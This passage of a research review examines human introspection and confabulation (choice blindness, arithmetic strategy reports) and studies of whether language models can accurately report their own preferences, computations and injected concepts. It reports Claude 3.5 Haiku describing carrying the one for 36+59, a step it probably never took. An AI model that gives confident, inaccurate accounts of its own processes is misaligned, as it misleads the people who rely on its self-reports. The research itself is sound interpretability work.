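Johansson and colleagues were more optimistic. They thought the debate had stalled partly because researchers lacked reports that they knew were false and could compare with ordinary ones. A year earlier, the group had found a way to produce such reports. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

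The 120 participants made 15 choices each, three of which the experimenter swapped. They noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately and 26% in all, including those they mentioned later. In most of the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down seconds before. The researchers named this effect *choice blindness*.

Independent raters found that people were no less emotional, specific or certain when explaining a swapped choice than when explaining a real one. In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues collected reports from another 80 people and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 given after unnoticed swaps. They counted different kinds of words and used a statistical method to compare the explanations' meaning, and found very few differences with either approach.

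Choice blindness is clearer evidence of confabulation than the stocking experiment, because a reason that applies only to the face participants were handed cannot have caused them to choose the other one. Participants explain swapped choices and real choices in similar ways, but this does not prove that they also invent their reasons for real choices, since a true explanation and a false one can sound the same.

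Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) note that researchers usually describe these explanations as sincere. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out an alternative, that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. More recent evidence suggests that trust in the experimenter plays some part. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants were more likely to report a mismatch when they had been given reason to think the experimenter was incompetent. They may have checked the photographs more carefully or simply been more willing to speak up.

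### Guided interviews

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students. Each student again explained three swapped choices. For two of these, the experimenter asked why they had chosen the face. For the third, the experimenter left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to return mentally to the moment of choosing and describe what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked why they had made the choice.

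After these interviews, the students detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% when they had answered the usual question, even though the delay before they saw the photograph again was much longer with the interviews. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can become aware of them with expert help.

The detection rates show that the interview helped students remember which face they had chosen, but not that the students accurately described how they had chosen it. Some students said that they had mentally laid one face over the other like a tracing, but the study did not independently measure whether they had. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest using recordings of eye movements to check what people say about the order in which they looked at the faces. The interviewers also knew which photographs had been swapped. The researchers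 defend this, arguing that the transcripts contain no hints about the content of the photographs and that the purpose of the interview was to encourage accurate recall.

The experiment shows that the form of the question matters. People who are asked why they chose a face can look at the photograph in their hand and find something to like about it, but they have to use their memory when they are asked to recall what they did.

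### Evidence that people know how they weigh options

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, returned to the observer control with better methods. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives an option the value

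V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the option's score on an attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. The person then chooses the option with the higher value.

Many people simplify this procedure. They may base their decision on a single attribute, treat all the attributes they consider as equally important, or note which option is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues worked out which weights and which combination of these shortcuts best fitted each person's choices, then compared the results with what the person reported. Only 40% of these participants followed the full procedure, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used.

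People knew their weights well. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and those that fitted the person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. The averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without the participants who had used only one attribute and so had the easy task of naming it. For homes, 147 decision scientists had expected an average of only 0.44.

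Participants were less successful at reporting their method. They identified the right combination of shortcuts in 35% to 47% of cases, compared with about 17% for random guessing. This score is not directly comparable with the score for identifying factors, because the two measure different things. Still, participants seem to have known more about which factors mattered than about how they combined them.

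The observers in this experiment had much more information than those of Nisbett and Bellows. Each saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The original participants received no bonus for accuracy, but their reports were better. For weights, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, while the participants' was higher by 0.17 and 0.25 respectively. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method.

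This result meets the standard for awareness that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, and it contradicts their prediction that people would be no better than observers at explaining their own decisions. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation, although participants might have used other private knowledge, such as memories of choosing a home. That alternative is less likely because people with more experience of such choices did not give more accurate reports, and observers who resembled a participant in age, background and so on did not make better guesses about that participant.

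The conditions favoured self-knowledge, because a table listed the relevant attributes and the researchers told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers had no such list, and one would probably not have included position. People may know how much they care about the size of a home and still not know that they favour the option on the right. Morris and colleagues suggest a test that would cover both kinds of influence: change people's decision processes with subtle visual cues, and see whether they can report the change.

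Their results also depend on the models they fitted to people's choices. These models assume that a participant used the same weights and method throughout, and allow only a few possible methods. The researchers also did not test for knowledge of the finer details of the process, which they think people are less likely to have. The study is good evidence that people can report what they weighed in a deliberate choice, but it does not show that they can observe how their minds did the weighing.

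### How far the comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku goes

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 fits the pattern that Nisbett and Wilson describe. The model said it carried the one, which is the common account of how people add, and someone who knew only the question and the answer would probably have given the same explanation. By the standard of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers, the explanation would not be evidence of privileged access to the model's own computation even if the model had actually carried.

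The model expressed no doubt in its explanation, and participants who explained swapped photographs sounded as certain as those who explained real choices. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be most confident when a cause is easy to think of, has few plausible alternatives and follows from an explicit rule of their culture. The school method of addition meets all these conditions. Confabulation requires a sincere account, and the similar tone does not show whether the model's account was sincere.

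The shoppers left out a factor that had influenced them, whereas Haiku described a step that it probably never took. Its account is closer to those of Maier's participants who credited the useless hint, or of people who praised a face they had rejected. But even these people were giving reasons for a decision or naming the source of an idea, not describing a calculation step by step.

People and models also learn their explanations differently. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be fairly accurate about decisions for which they have learned formal rules, especially if others regularly check that they follow them. Their examples include clinicians reading personality tests and mechanics diagnosing a faulty car. A pupil learning column addition is in a similar position, because the teacher explains the method, supplies the words for it and checks the working. The pupil's "I carried the one"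 could therefore be right without introspection. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Haiku learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. If so, Nisbett and Wilson's theory is no reason to expect the model's explanation to be accurate.

The studies used different kinds of evidence to establish the true process. Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, which can show that position influenced shoppers but not how any particular shopper chose. Morris and colleagues studied individuals, but inferred how each person decided from their choices. The evidence from inside Haiku is much more direct. However, it covers only one sum, whereas the human experiments found similar errors in hundreds of people and many kinds of judgement.

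## How well people report the way they did a sum

Psychologists who ask people how they worked out a sum get a list of steps, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku gave. They can't trace the steps inside a person's head, so they usually compare the report with how long the person took. Someone who counts "8, 9, 10, 11" to add 7 and 4 should take longer than someone who remembers the answer.

### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

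Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave children problems of the form a+b−b, such as 18+5−5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or notice that the fives cancel and answer 18. The researchers tested 39 German second graders and continued with the 31 who did not use this shortcut in the first of eight weekly sessions. In four of the later sessions, one group got only problems that the shortcut could solve, while half of the other group's problems were ordinary ones of the form a+b−c.

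The children explained each answer immediately after giving it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how the researchers used these explanations along with how long each answer took. If a child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said they had not added or subtracted, the researchers recorded a conscious use of the shortcut. If the child met the first two conditions but said they had worked the answer out, the researchers recorded an unconscious use. They reasoned that nobody in the study could add and subtract that quickly. Trials they classed as calculation took at least 8 seconds.

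Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. They took an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before the first unconscious use and less than 3 seconds on that trial. In the group that saw only shortcut problems, children used the shortcut unconsciously on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment.

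On those trials, the children described the standard way to do the problem, which they had been using until a few minutes earlier. Siegler and Stern found that 80% of children who saw only shortcut problems reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it, so the children had the words to describe it. Noticing the shortcut but keeping quiet because it felt like cheating would not explain the delay, since a child would have had the same reason to keep quiet five trials later.

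Siegler and Araya later built a computer simulation of the discovery. In the simulation, a child can describe a method only when

number of uses × average time per use

exceeds a threshold. By this rule, a 3-second shortcut needs four uses to reach the level that a 12-second calculation reaches in one. Because the researchers designed the simulation to reproduce the children's behaviour, it is not independent evidence for the rule. It does suggest a more charitable reading of the false reports. In the simulation, the shortcut interrupts a calculation that is already under way, and the interruption comes earlier with practice. A child who said "I added" may therefore have started to add.

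### Reports of slow steps

Adults' reports of how they did a sum often fit well with how long they took. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) timed 90 students at the University of Geneva on all 81 sums from 1+1 to 9+9, six times each. A week later, the students did each sum once more and described how they had done it. The researchers had given them examples of four methods: remembering the answer, counting up, splitting a number (7+4 as 7+3+1) and adjusting an easier sum (9+7 as 10+7−1).

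The more often students reported remembering the answer to a sum, the faster they answered it on average, with a correlation of −0.90 between reports and times across the 81 sums. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because anyone could guess that people remember 2+1 and have to work out 8+6. An outsider's guesses might correlate with the times almost as well.

The times for particular methods are harder to explain in this way. When the two numbers were different and totalled more than 10, students said they had remembered the answer only 24% of the time. When they said they had counted, their times rose with the smaller number (a correlation of 0.74), as expected if they started from the larger number and counted up. When they said they had split a number, their times fell as the gap between the two numbers widened (−0.78), which also makes sense because 9+3 needs only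 a small step to reach 10 and leaves an easy remainder. Few students could have known these patterns and matched their reports to them.

Studies of multiplication have had similar results. *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* covers 106 Dutch children, whose reports largely matched known patterns of speed and error. LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues (1996) asked undergraduates how they did single-digit multiplications. The students reported remembering the answer about 80% of the time, but they also described working out 6×7 as 6×6 plus 6, or reciting 5, 10, 15 for 3×5.

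Ericsson and Simon expected people to report reliably on what they attend to, and someone who counts from 7 to 11, aloud or silently, attends to every number on the way. Similarly, a person who adds 36 and 59 in columns on paper has to keep the carried 1 in mind or write it down, and can probably report it accurately. These experiments tested a different kind of report, such as how the person knew that 6 and 9 make 15.

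### When the question changes the method

In most of these experiments, participants knew they would be asked about their method after each sum, so they could choose a method with the question in mind. Their reports could therefore be accurate about a method they would not otherwise have used. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked about its method only after it had answered.

In 2001, Kirk and Ashcraft found that the strategies adults reported for simple arithmetic depended on the instructions they received. This result challenged researchers who had relied on such reports, and it is why Uittenhove and colleagues waited until the second week to ask their questions. The instructions may change only how people describe their sums, which would make some reports false, or they may change how people do the sums, so that every report could be true. If speed or accuracy also changes, the instructions have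 affected more than the description.

Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, looked for such changes. They gave 64 adults single-digit multiplication problems, sometimes telling them to be fast and sometimes to be accurate, and asked half of them to describe their methods. Adults who were less fluent at arithmetic became slower and more accurate when they had to describe their methods. They also responded more strongly than others to the instructions about speed and accuracy, but only when they had to give descriptions. Having to describe their methods did not change the performance of adults with average or high fluency, so for them, at least, reports seem to be a reasonable guide to what they would have done anyway. Less fluent adults may be more affected because they have memorised fewer answers and so more often have to choose a method.

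The way people are asked to explain their work can matter too. *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols* describes a study of 99 fourteen-year-olds. During and after each problem, 58 of them explained their work in writing and 41 explained it aloud. The two groups used different mixes of strategies from the first session.

In *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (2010), Metcalfe notes that some psychologists regard self-reports as closer to opinions than to measurements. In 2007, Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol proposed replacing them with a test of how well people still recognised the original numbers after answering, on the theory that a long calculation would weaken their memory of them. Metcalfe found that the results also reflected the effort of switching from arithmetic to a memory test, and that the method missed at least one factor already known to affect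 people's choice of strategy. Researchers still have to rely on self-reports to find out how an adult did a particular sum.

### Remembering or counting very fast

For small sums, most adults say they just remembered the answer. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether this is true.

In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that first graders adding two numbers took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if they were counting up. Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer, which seemed too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults remember the answer on most trials and count slowly on about 5% of them, which fits the data because 5% of 410 is about 20.

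Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, proposed instead that adults count so quickly and automatically that they mistake it for remembering. They analysed how long 92 adults took to add numbers from 1 to 4, and also found that times rose by about 20 milliseconds per unit when the two numbers differed. But nobody had asked these adults how they did the sums, so some of them may have been counting deliberately.

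Uittenhove and colleagues designed the Geneva study to remove that doubt. They selected 51 students who said they had remembered the answer to all 12 sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4, and to at least 90% of all sums up to 10. The table shows how much these students' times rose for each unit added to the total, using only the sums they said they had remembered.

| Type of sum, with totals up to 10 | Example | Change per unit |
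|---|---|---|
| Different numbers, both 4 or less | 3+2 | +47 ms |
| Doubles | 3+3 | +8 ms |
| 1 plus a number above 4 | 7+1 | +7 ms |
| Other sums with a number above 4 | 6+3 | −5 ms |

The easiest sums, which people learn first and practise most, showed by far the largest increase. The increase was steeper in the third of students with the lowest working-memory scores (70 milliseconds per unit) than in the highest third (29 milliseconds). Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that the students were stepping through the number sequence and were aware only of the number they reached. They think the process is limited to 4 because people can hold only about four items in attention at once.

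In 2012, Fayol and Thevenot found more evidence of a hidden procedure. Adults answered sums such as 2+3 faster when they saw the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers, as if the sign had started a routine. Showing the multiplication sign early did not speed up multiplication.

If this account is right, the 51 students misreported how they did the sums they knew best. A fast answer with no noticeable steps feels the same whether it came from memory or from an automatic count, so a student could naturally infer from the speed that they had remembered it.

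Chen and Campbell (2017), in *“Compacted” procedures for adults’ simple addition*, reject the counting account. In the Geneva data, the 51 students answered 1+4 and 4+1 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2+3 and 3+2, although counting through both numbers takes five steps in each case. Chen and Campbell also tried an existing model of memory in which similar sums compete, slowing recall more as the numbers grow. The model contains no counting, but its predictions for the 12 sums correlated at 0.964 with the students' times.

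They also raise a problem with when the reports were collected. The students did each sum six times in the first week but described their methods only in the second. A student who had counted at first might have learned the answer by then. Slow counting trials would then have stayed in the analysis and produced the rise in times. In that case, the students' reports were true of the second week, but the researchers applied them to trials from the first.

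Practice experiments are also evidence against automatic counting. Practising a procedure should make people faster at it, even on new numbers. Campbell and Beech found that practising some sums did not speed up similar ones. Practice at adding 0 did carry over to other numbers, presumably because people apply a rule there.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) reply in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* that the memory model also predicts rising times for the remaining small sums, where the Geneva study found no rise. Chen and Campbell had found a steady rise up to a total of 8, but only after excluding totals of 9 and 10, which they thought people found unusually easy to remember. Thevenot and Barrouillet see no evidence in the data that those totals are unusually easy to remember.

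Newer work has not settled whether quick answers come from memory or automatic counting. *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* reports that the older children still took longer on larger ordinary sums, and interprets this as support for memory. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* favours automatic counting, because brain activity becomes more sensitive to the size of very small sums with age. It also notes that self-reports cannot show whether memory or an automatic procedure has replaced deliberate counting. If the reports are right, it may be because people say "I just remembered" about any quick answer.

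### Response times and interventions

This dispute has lasted because a response time is a single number that covers everything between seeing a sum and speaking. Larger sums can take longer because of automatic counting, slow counting on a few trials, or competition between memories. Averages also hide whether a person always takes slightly longer or occasionally takes much longer. The evidence is stronger when two methods differ by several seconds, as in the children's shortcut, than when researchers must interpret a difference of 45 milliseconds.

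Timing data show only how long a process took. Researchers changed one part of Haiku's computation by suppressing its "ends in 6" features, and the last digit of the answer changed. A comparable experiment on automatic counting would interrupt the count partway, but nobody can yet interrupt a person's thinking so precisely. If the person was counting, the answer should fall short by the number of missed steps, whereas if they were remembering, it might be missing or belong to a similar sum.

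*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7+4=12 were correct. In some conditions, they also had to do a second task or repeat sounds aloud, which interferes with silent speech. Fewer people then reported counting, and more reported remembering the answer. Counting in words depends on silent speech, so this is the change one would expect if the reports were accurate. But because people changed their method in these conditions, their performance there is weak evidence of how they do sums when nothing interferes.

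## Models trained to describe their own decisions and computations

Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added numbers because its training never rewarded it for matching its explanations to its procedures. If they are right, training a model on accurate descriptions of itself should reduce the mismatch. Researchers have obtained the correct answers needed for such training in two ways, by giving a model preferences that they chose and by measuring what happens inside it.

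### Preferences with known weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught randomly generated preferences to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each of 100 characters made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and preferred the option with the higher weighted total, as in the standard model that Morris and colleagues used for people's choices. The training data included 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

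The researchers estimated the weights each model had learned by having it make new choices for each character and finding the weights that best fitted those choices. These estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

They then asked the models to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two flats and to state how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without revealing the choice. Each request was a separate conversation, so a model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The stated weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth's preferences were random and he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For versions of the two models that had not trained on the choices, the correlations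 were 0.10 and −0.01.

A second round of training used examples of correct reports for half of the characters. The models' reports about the other half improved to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below what Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. When the models chose on behalf of new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than a list of weights. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random preferences, because a model's untrained idea of what Jean Valjean would like probably follows common sense, so an outsider could guess it too.

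Plunkett and colleagues did not test how the models arrived at their reports. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to state Macbeth's weights, so that it could answer without examining anything. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise distinguish such stored self-knowledge from monitoring a computation as it happens. A person can say that they dislike noise without observing how they chose a particular flat. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, was asked about one particular sum.

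### Whether a report and a decision share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose internals they could examine. They trained the models on choices but never on reports. The largest model learned to make the decisions long before it could describe them. Early in training, its learned weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its learned weights. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

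Most of the smaller models eventually chose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate. Two of them tended to report the opposite of their real weights, and the researchers cannot explain why.

The researchers compared the early and late versions of the largest model by removing the effects of training from successive groups of layers. The late version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the early version. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if the information is available before the layers that put it into words. They tested a related prediction on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences accurately when training changed all 40 layers. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate.

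Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether the same parts of a model produced its choices and its reports. They estimated how much each trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. To check these estimates, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its performance on the other task the model recovered. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount.

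This method tests whether a true report comes from the process it describes, which accuracy scores cannot show. The researchers call a model a "correct confabulator" if its reports are true but do not come from that process. The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test cannot yet identify a correct confabulator with confidence.

### Training on internal facts

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about a model's internals. They used experiments on the target model to determine the correct answers to three kinds of question:

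1. *Feature descriptions.* What kind of text activates this feature? If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The researchers inserted the feature itself into the explaining model's input, in the place of a word.
2. *Activation patching.* What happens to the output if an activation changes? For example, the target model reads "Paris is the capital of", but one of its activations comes from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model has to predict whether the answer will change and what it will become.
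3. *Input ablation.* Would the model answer a multiple-choice question differently if the prompt did not contain a hint such as "Hint: B"?

Another language model scored how closely each feature description matched an existing label. Its judgements agreed with people's about 81% of the time. The researchers also tested how well each description predicted where the feature would be active. For the other two tasks, an answer counted as an exact match only if it correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

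The table compares a model trained to explain itself, a different model trained on the same questions, and a model with no such training.

| Task and target model | Trained on itself | Different model | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B (judge's score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching, Qwen3-8B (exact match) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Input ablation, Qwen3-8B (exact match) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

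Training made a much larger difference than the choice of model. Before training, Qwen3-8B said for only 8.6% of questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it did change the answer for about half of them. Training also taught more than memorised labels, since giving each new feature the label of the most similar training feature scored only 58.5.

Li and colleagues trained a copy of each target model and left the original unchanged. "Trained on itself" is therefore a slight simplification, because the trained copy was describing the model as it was before training.

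### Other models as observers

The middle column of the table is an observer control for the models. Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with observers who knew only the general situation, whereas the observer here received the same training examples as the model it was compared with. If the model still does better, it may be using information that the observer does not have.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version of this test in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of their own replies, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They then trained other models on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time after training on it. GPT-4o was also better at predicting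 its own behaviour (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's (36.6%). More training would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. A model could likewise work out 36+59 internally and predict that its answer would be odd, without needing to know how it did the sum.

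The advantage of predicting one's own behavior also disappeared on one test. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway its answers, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

#### The problem of similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model may predict itself better than a very different model does only because it is always most similar to itself, much as one twin might guess the other's choices better than a stranger could.

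They examined 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. For pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, they measured each model's actual preference as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, then tested whether its answers matched its own probabilities better than those of similar models. Once they had accounted for similarity, they found no extra advantage for a model's own probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

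Binder and colleagues' models needed training to predict themselves well, and these models had none, so this result does not refute theirs. The grammar experiment also left little self-knowledge to detect, because the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. But the result does show that an observer should be as similar as possible to the model it evaluates.

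Li and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features with other models' descriptions of them. Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, scored 77.0, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B's own 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which a closely related model can also have. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes models' success at predicting themselves in earlier studies to access to their own learned abstractions, but does not take this success as evidence that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

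#### A stricter standard and newer results

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a method more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a patient who learns of their fever from a thermometer. The patient's report is true, but anyone could have read the thermometer.

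They applied this standard to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always said their temperature was high, whatever it really was. These models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were after reading the same sentence.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables in the code. Training improved models' predictions considerably. But when Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about both models, neither was better at predicting itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only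 the transcript, did about as well as the trained models.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did when both received the same record of a model's past behaviour. The analyst's predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with what the model did, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions.

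*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the strongest recent evidence for privileged access. The experiment replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do in related cases. But the replacements came only from other model families, so a model from the same family might have explained the answer equally well.

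Models have the clearest advantage over outsiders when they predict their own next few words or interpret their own activations. The advantage often vanishes for tendencies that an outsider can learn from examples. Hints are an exception to this pattern, since Li and colleagues found a large advantage where Binder and colleagues had found none.

Research on machine introspection has used other models as outside observers since at least 2024. A forum post in August 2026 claimed that experiments had dropped such observers, which Nisbett and Wilson had used, but the post was based on a review of one collection of forum posts, 22 of them about language models. The claim may be true of that collection. The criticism does apply to the experiments of Plunkett and colleagues, where the only observer was a weak one, the untrained version of each model. A stronger observer would have been trained on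 the same 5,000 choices.

### An observer for 36+59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying fails both Nisbett and Wilson's standard and that of Song, Lederman and colleagues, because another language model that saw only the addition problem and the answer could give the same account with no more computation.

Even a correct account of how a model adds would not prove that the model can observe its own computation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues described two pathways that a language model uses for addition, one that estimates the total and one that looks up the last digit. Newer models may have trained on text that discusses this finding, so a model could give the same description because it has read that language models add this way. If it also happened to add this way, its account would be correct but still a confabulation.

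Random preferences avoid this problem, because a model could not have learned from existing text that Macbeth wants low ceilings. An equivalent test for arithmetic would train copies of one model to add by different procedures, without giving them any text about those procedures. If each copy then described its own procedure, general knowledge could not explain why the descriptions differed.

### From reporting weights to reporting steps

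The studies of preferences show that a model can learn to report accurately on some of what drives its decisions, so a mismatch is not inevitable in every kind of self-report. But weights do not determine the steps. Suppose a model gives weights w₁ to w₅ to five attributes of two flats, which score a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₅. It could calculate a total for each flat and subtract one from the other, or it could compare the flats attribute by attribute and add up the weighted differences. The result is the same:

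(w₁a₁ + … + w₅a₅) − (w₁b₁ + … + w₅b₅) = w₁(a₁−b₁) + … + w₅(a₅−b₅).

Both procedures always lead to the same choice, and the same report of the weights would be correct for both. So even a perfect score on the test used by Plunkett and colleagues would not show that a model could identify which procedure it had followed.

The activation-patching questions are closer to questions about steps, because they are about how an internal state affects the output. But each question covers a single change, and the examples involve recalling facts, not calculating. Singh and colleagues add that using an internal state differs from representing it as one's own. A model that labels a film review as positive also relies on its internal states, but people don't usually call that introspection.

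No published study appears to have trained a model to describe its own addition correctly. One obstacle is the lack of a confirmed description of how a model adds, which training would need as the correct answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody has established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm. The failed attempts to control a carry in Olmo-3 do not show what the model does instead.

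Training could go wrong even with a confirmed description. If researchers taught Haiku to say "I estimated the total and looked up the last digit" after every sum, it might just learn a new stock phrase. The phrase could be accurate for 36+59 but false for a ten-digit sum, which the model may add differently.

Researchers could instead train a model on the results of interventions, as Li and colleagues did, without needing a complete account of how the model adds. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good candidate because Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that perform much of its addition. The model would have to predict how its answer to a sum would change if researchers switched off some of these neurons, such as the two that track whether the result is odd or even. Researchers would test it on sums and neurons left out of training, and compare it with Llama 3 8B and an unrelated model trained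 on the same examples. If Llama 3.1 8B did better than both, it would be using information about its own addition that even the closely related Llama 3 8B lacked.

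## Which internal states a model can report without being trained to

When people ask a model how it reached an answer, the model usually has no special training in describing itself. Researchers have looked for internal states that such a model can still report. Some put a known state into the model and test whether the model reports it when asked. Others identify states that the model can readily put into words, then check which computations use them.

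### Injecting a concept

Researchers can check a report about an internal state only if they know what the state is. Lindsey's solution, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, was to create the state. The method, *concept injection*, works as follows:

1. Give the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
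2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector v that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. During that question and the reply, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength.

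The word "bread" doesn't appear in the conversation, so a model that names it must have got it from its activations. But injecting the concept also makes the model more likely to talk about bread whatever the question, and the model could then infer the injection from its own reply. Lindsey therefore counted a report as correct only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

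Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

That rate is meaningful only because the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injection might have made the models say yes to everything, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The share of yes answers did not rise. The model might also have said yes because that answer let it talk about an injected concept such as bread. When the prompt invited Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept after saying no, it still detected 18% of injections.

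Opus 4.1 did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked it only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested real awareness of that concept.

Even the successful reports included details that nobody could check. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be embellishments.

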